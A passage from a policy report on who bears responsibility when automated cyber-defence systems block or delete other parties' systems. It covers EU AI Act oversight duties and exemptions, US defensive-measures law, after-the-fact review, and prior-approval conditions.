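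### Private companies that block or disrupt

Private companies carry out most automatic blocking, and their legal position depends largely on whose system they affect. A hospital supplier may isolate its own ordering server, although a hospital might claim damages for late deliveries if their contract allows it. If an internet provider blocks an honest shop because it appears on a government agency's blocklist, the provider can blame the agency, and the agency can reply that it only supplied information. The shop needs one office that can correct the list for every provider and a rule on who compensates it for lost sales.

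Protecting companies from lawsuits encourages them to block quickly, but it also weakens their incentive to check what they block. A government could limit the protection to companies that follow an official list in good faith and remove wrong entries promptly.

Companies that interfere with other people's systems get much less protection. In 2015 the US Congress authorised companies to use "defensive measures", but excluded those that destroy or substantially harm another organisation's system or data without its consent. A company that wiped the laboratory's disk on its own initiative could not use that law as a defence.

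### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An operator with 30 seconds and no information about the server's owner would hardly meet this standard. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, so a human on the loop can be enough.

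These duties would not apply to the agency, because the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. The same exclusion would probably cover a hackback by Germany's BND. The Act does apply to ordinary police work, but its list of high-risk police uses, which includes evaluating evidence and profiling suspects, does not mention disabling servers.

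Much of the defensive software that companies use is also outside the oversight duty. The Act treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. But according to recital 55, in the Act's introductory explanation, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Software that only isolates infected computers at a water utility would therefore probably not be high-risk, though it could be if it also kept the pumps at a safe pressure.

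Because of the exemption, the Act requires no oversight of some software that could interrupt a city's water supply by mistake. Lawmakers may have wanted to avoid slowing down security tools, but a product can do the same harm whether it is sold for safety or for security. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them until as late as December 2027.

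### When review comes too late

Governments can try to make up for the lack of prior approval by reviewing automatic actions afterwards. Whether this works depends mainly on whether the owner knows about the action and whether anyone can undo it.

| | The owner is told | The owner is not told |
|---|---|---|
| **The action can be undone** | The owner can complain and get the system back. | An inspector can correct the mistake, but has to find it first. |
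| **The action cannot be undone** | A court can award money but cannot restore what was lost. | An inspector may prevent the next mistake, but the owner gets nothing unless the government comes forward. |

The Estonian proposal for later court review suits cases in the top left corner of the table. The laboratory's case is in the opposite corner, where only a decision made before the deletion could have saved the data. Such cases are the best argument for prior approval, which Japan's commission provides and Germany's control council provides for some operations.

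Later review can still improve future approvals. In its *Review of Communications Security Establishment (CSE)’s Active and Defensive Cyber Operations*, Canada's review agency, NSIRA, found that the operations it examined were lawful, but that CSE's applications lacked information the minister needed to make a fully informed decision. For example, they did not clearly explain how an operation could lead to the collection of information under a separate authorisation. CSE had also improved its planning after NSIRA's previous review.

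The minister approved the whole class of actions in advance, in January, and this did not protect the laboratory. The approval would have needed a condition that fitted the case, such as a ban on deleting data until a person had checked who owned the server. Even at an hour per check, fifty deletions a year would take one person about a week and a half.

The hardest case is an attack that is already endangering patients, can be stopped only by deletion, and leaves no time to ask an independent body. A senior officer on duty could approve the deletion and record the reasons. An independent review should then start automatically, because the owner may never learn enough to complain. The reviewer should have the power to tell the owner about the operation and order compensation, even if the agency would prefer to keep it secret.
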